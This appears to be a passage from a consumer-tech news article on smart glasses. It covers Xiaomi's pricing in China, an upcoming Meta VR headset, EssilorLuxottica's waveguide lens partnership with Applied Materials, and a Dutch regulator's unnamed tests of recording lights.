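Chinese makers compete more directly on price. In June 2025, the phone maker Xiaomi released camera glasses in China starting at 1,999 yuan, then about $280. Meta's $299 line was therefore not unusually cheap by Chinese standards, although buyers in Europe or America can't easily get the same service, prescriptions or returns for a pair sold only in China.

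The Meta VR Glasses, a virtual reality headset due in spring 2027 at $1,299.99, could also confuse shoppers. They connect by cable to a separate computer, and Meta promotes them for work and for watching films and sport. They are not a replacement for glasses worn in the street.

EssilorLuxottica is preparing for glasses with better displays. In June it agreed to develop lenses with Applied Materials, an American supplier of chipmaking equipment. They are working on waveguides, transparent layers that carry a projected image through the lens to the eye. Milleri told analysts that the two companies would share the patents and that he expected the project to become a joint venture. The technology could be used in later Meta glasses, but it could also make EssilorLuxottica less dependent on Meta.

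Glasses from another brand won't necessarily have a better recording light. The Dutch authority didn't name the brands it tested in the autumn, so its results can't help buyers choose.
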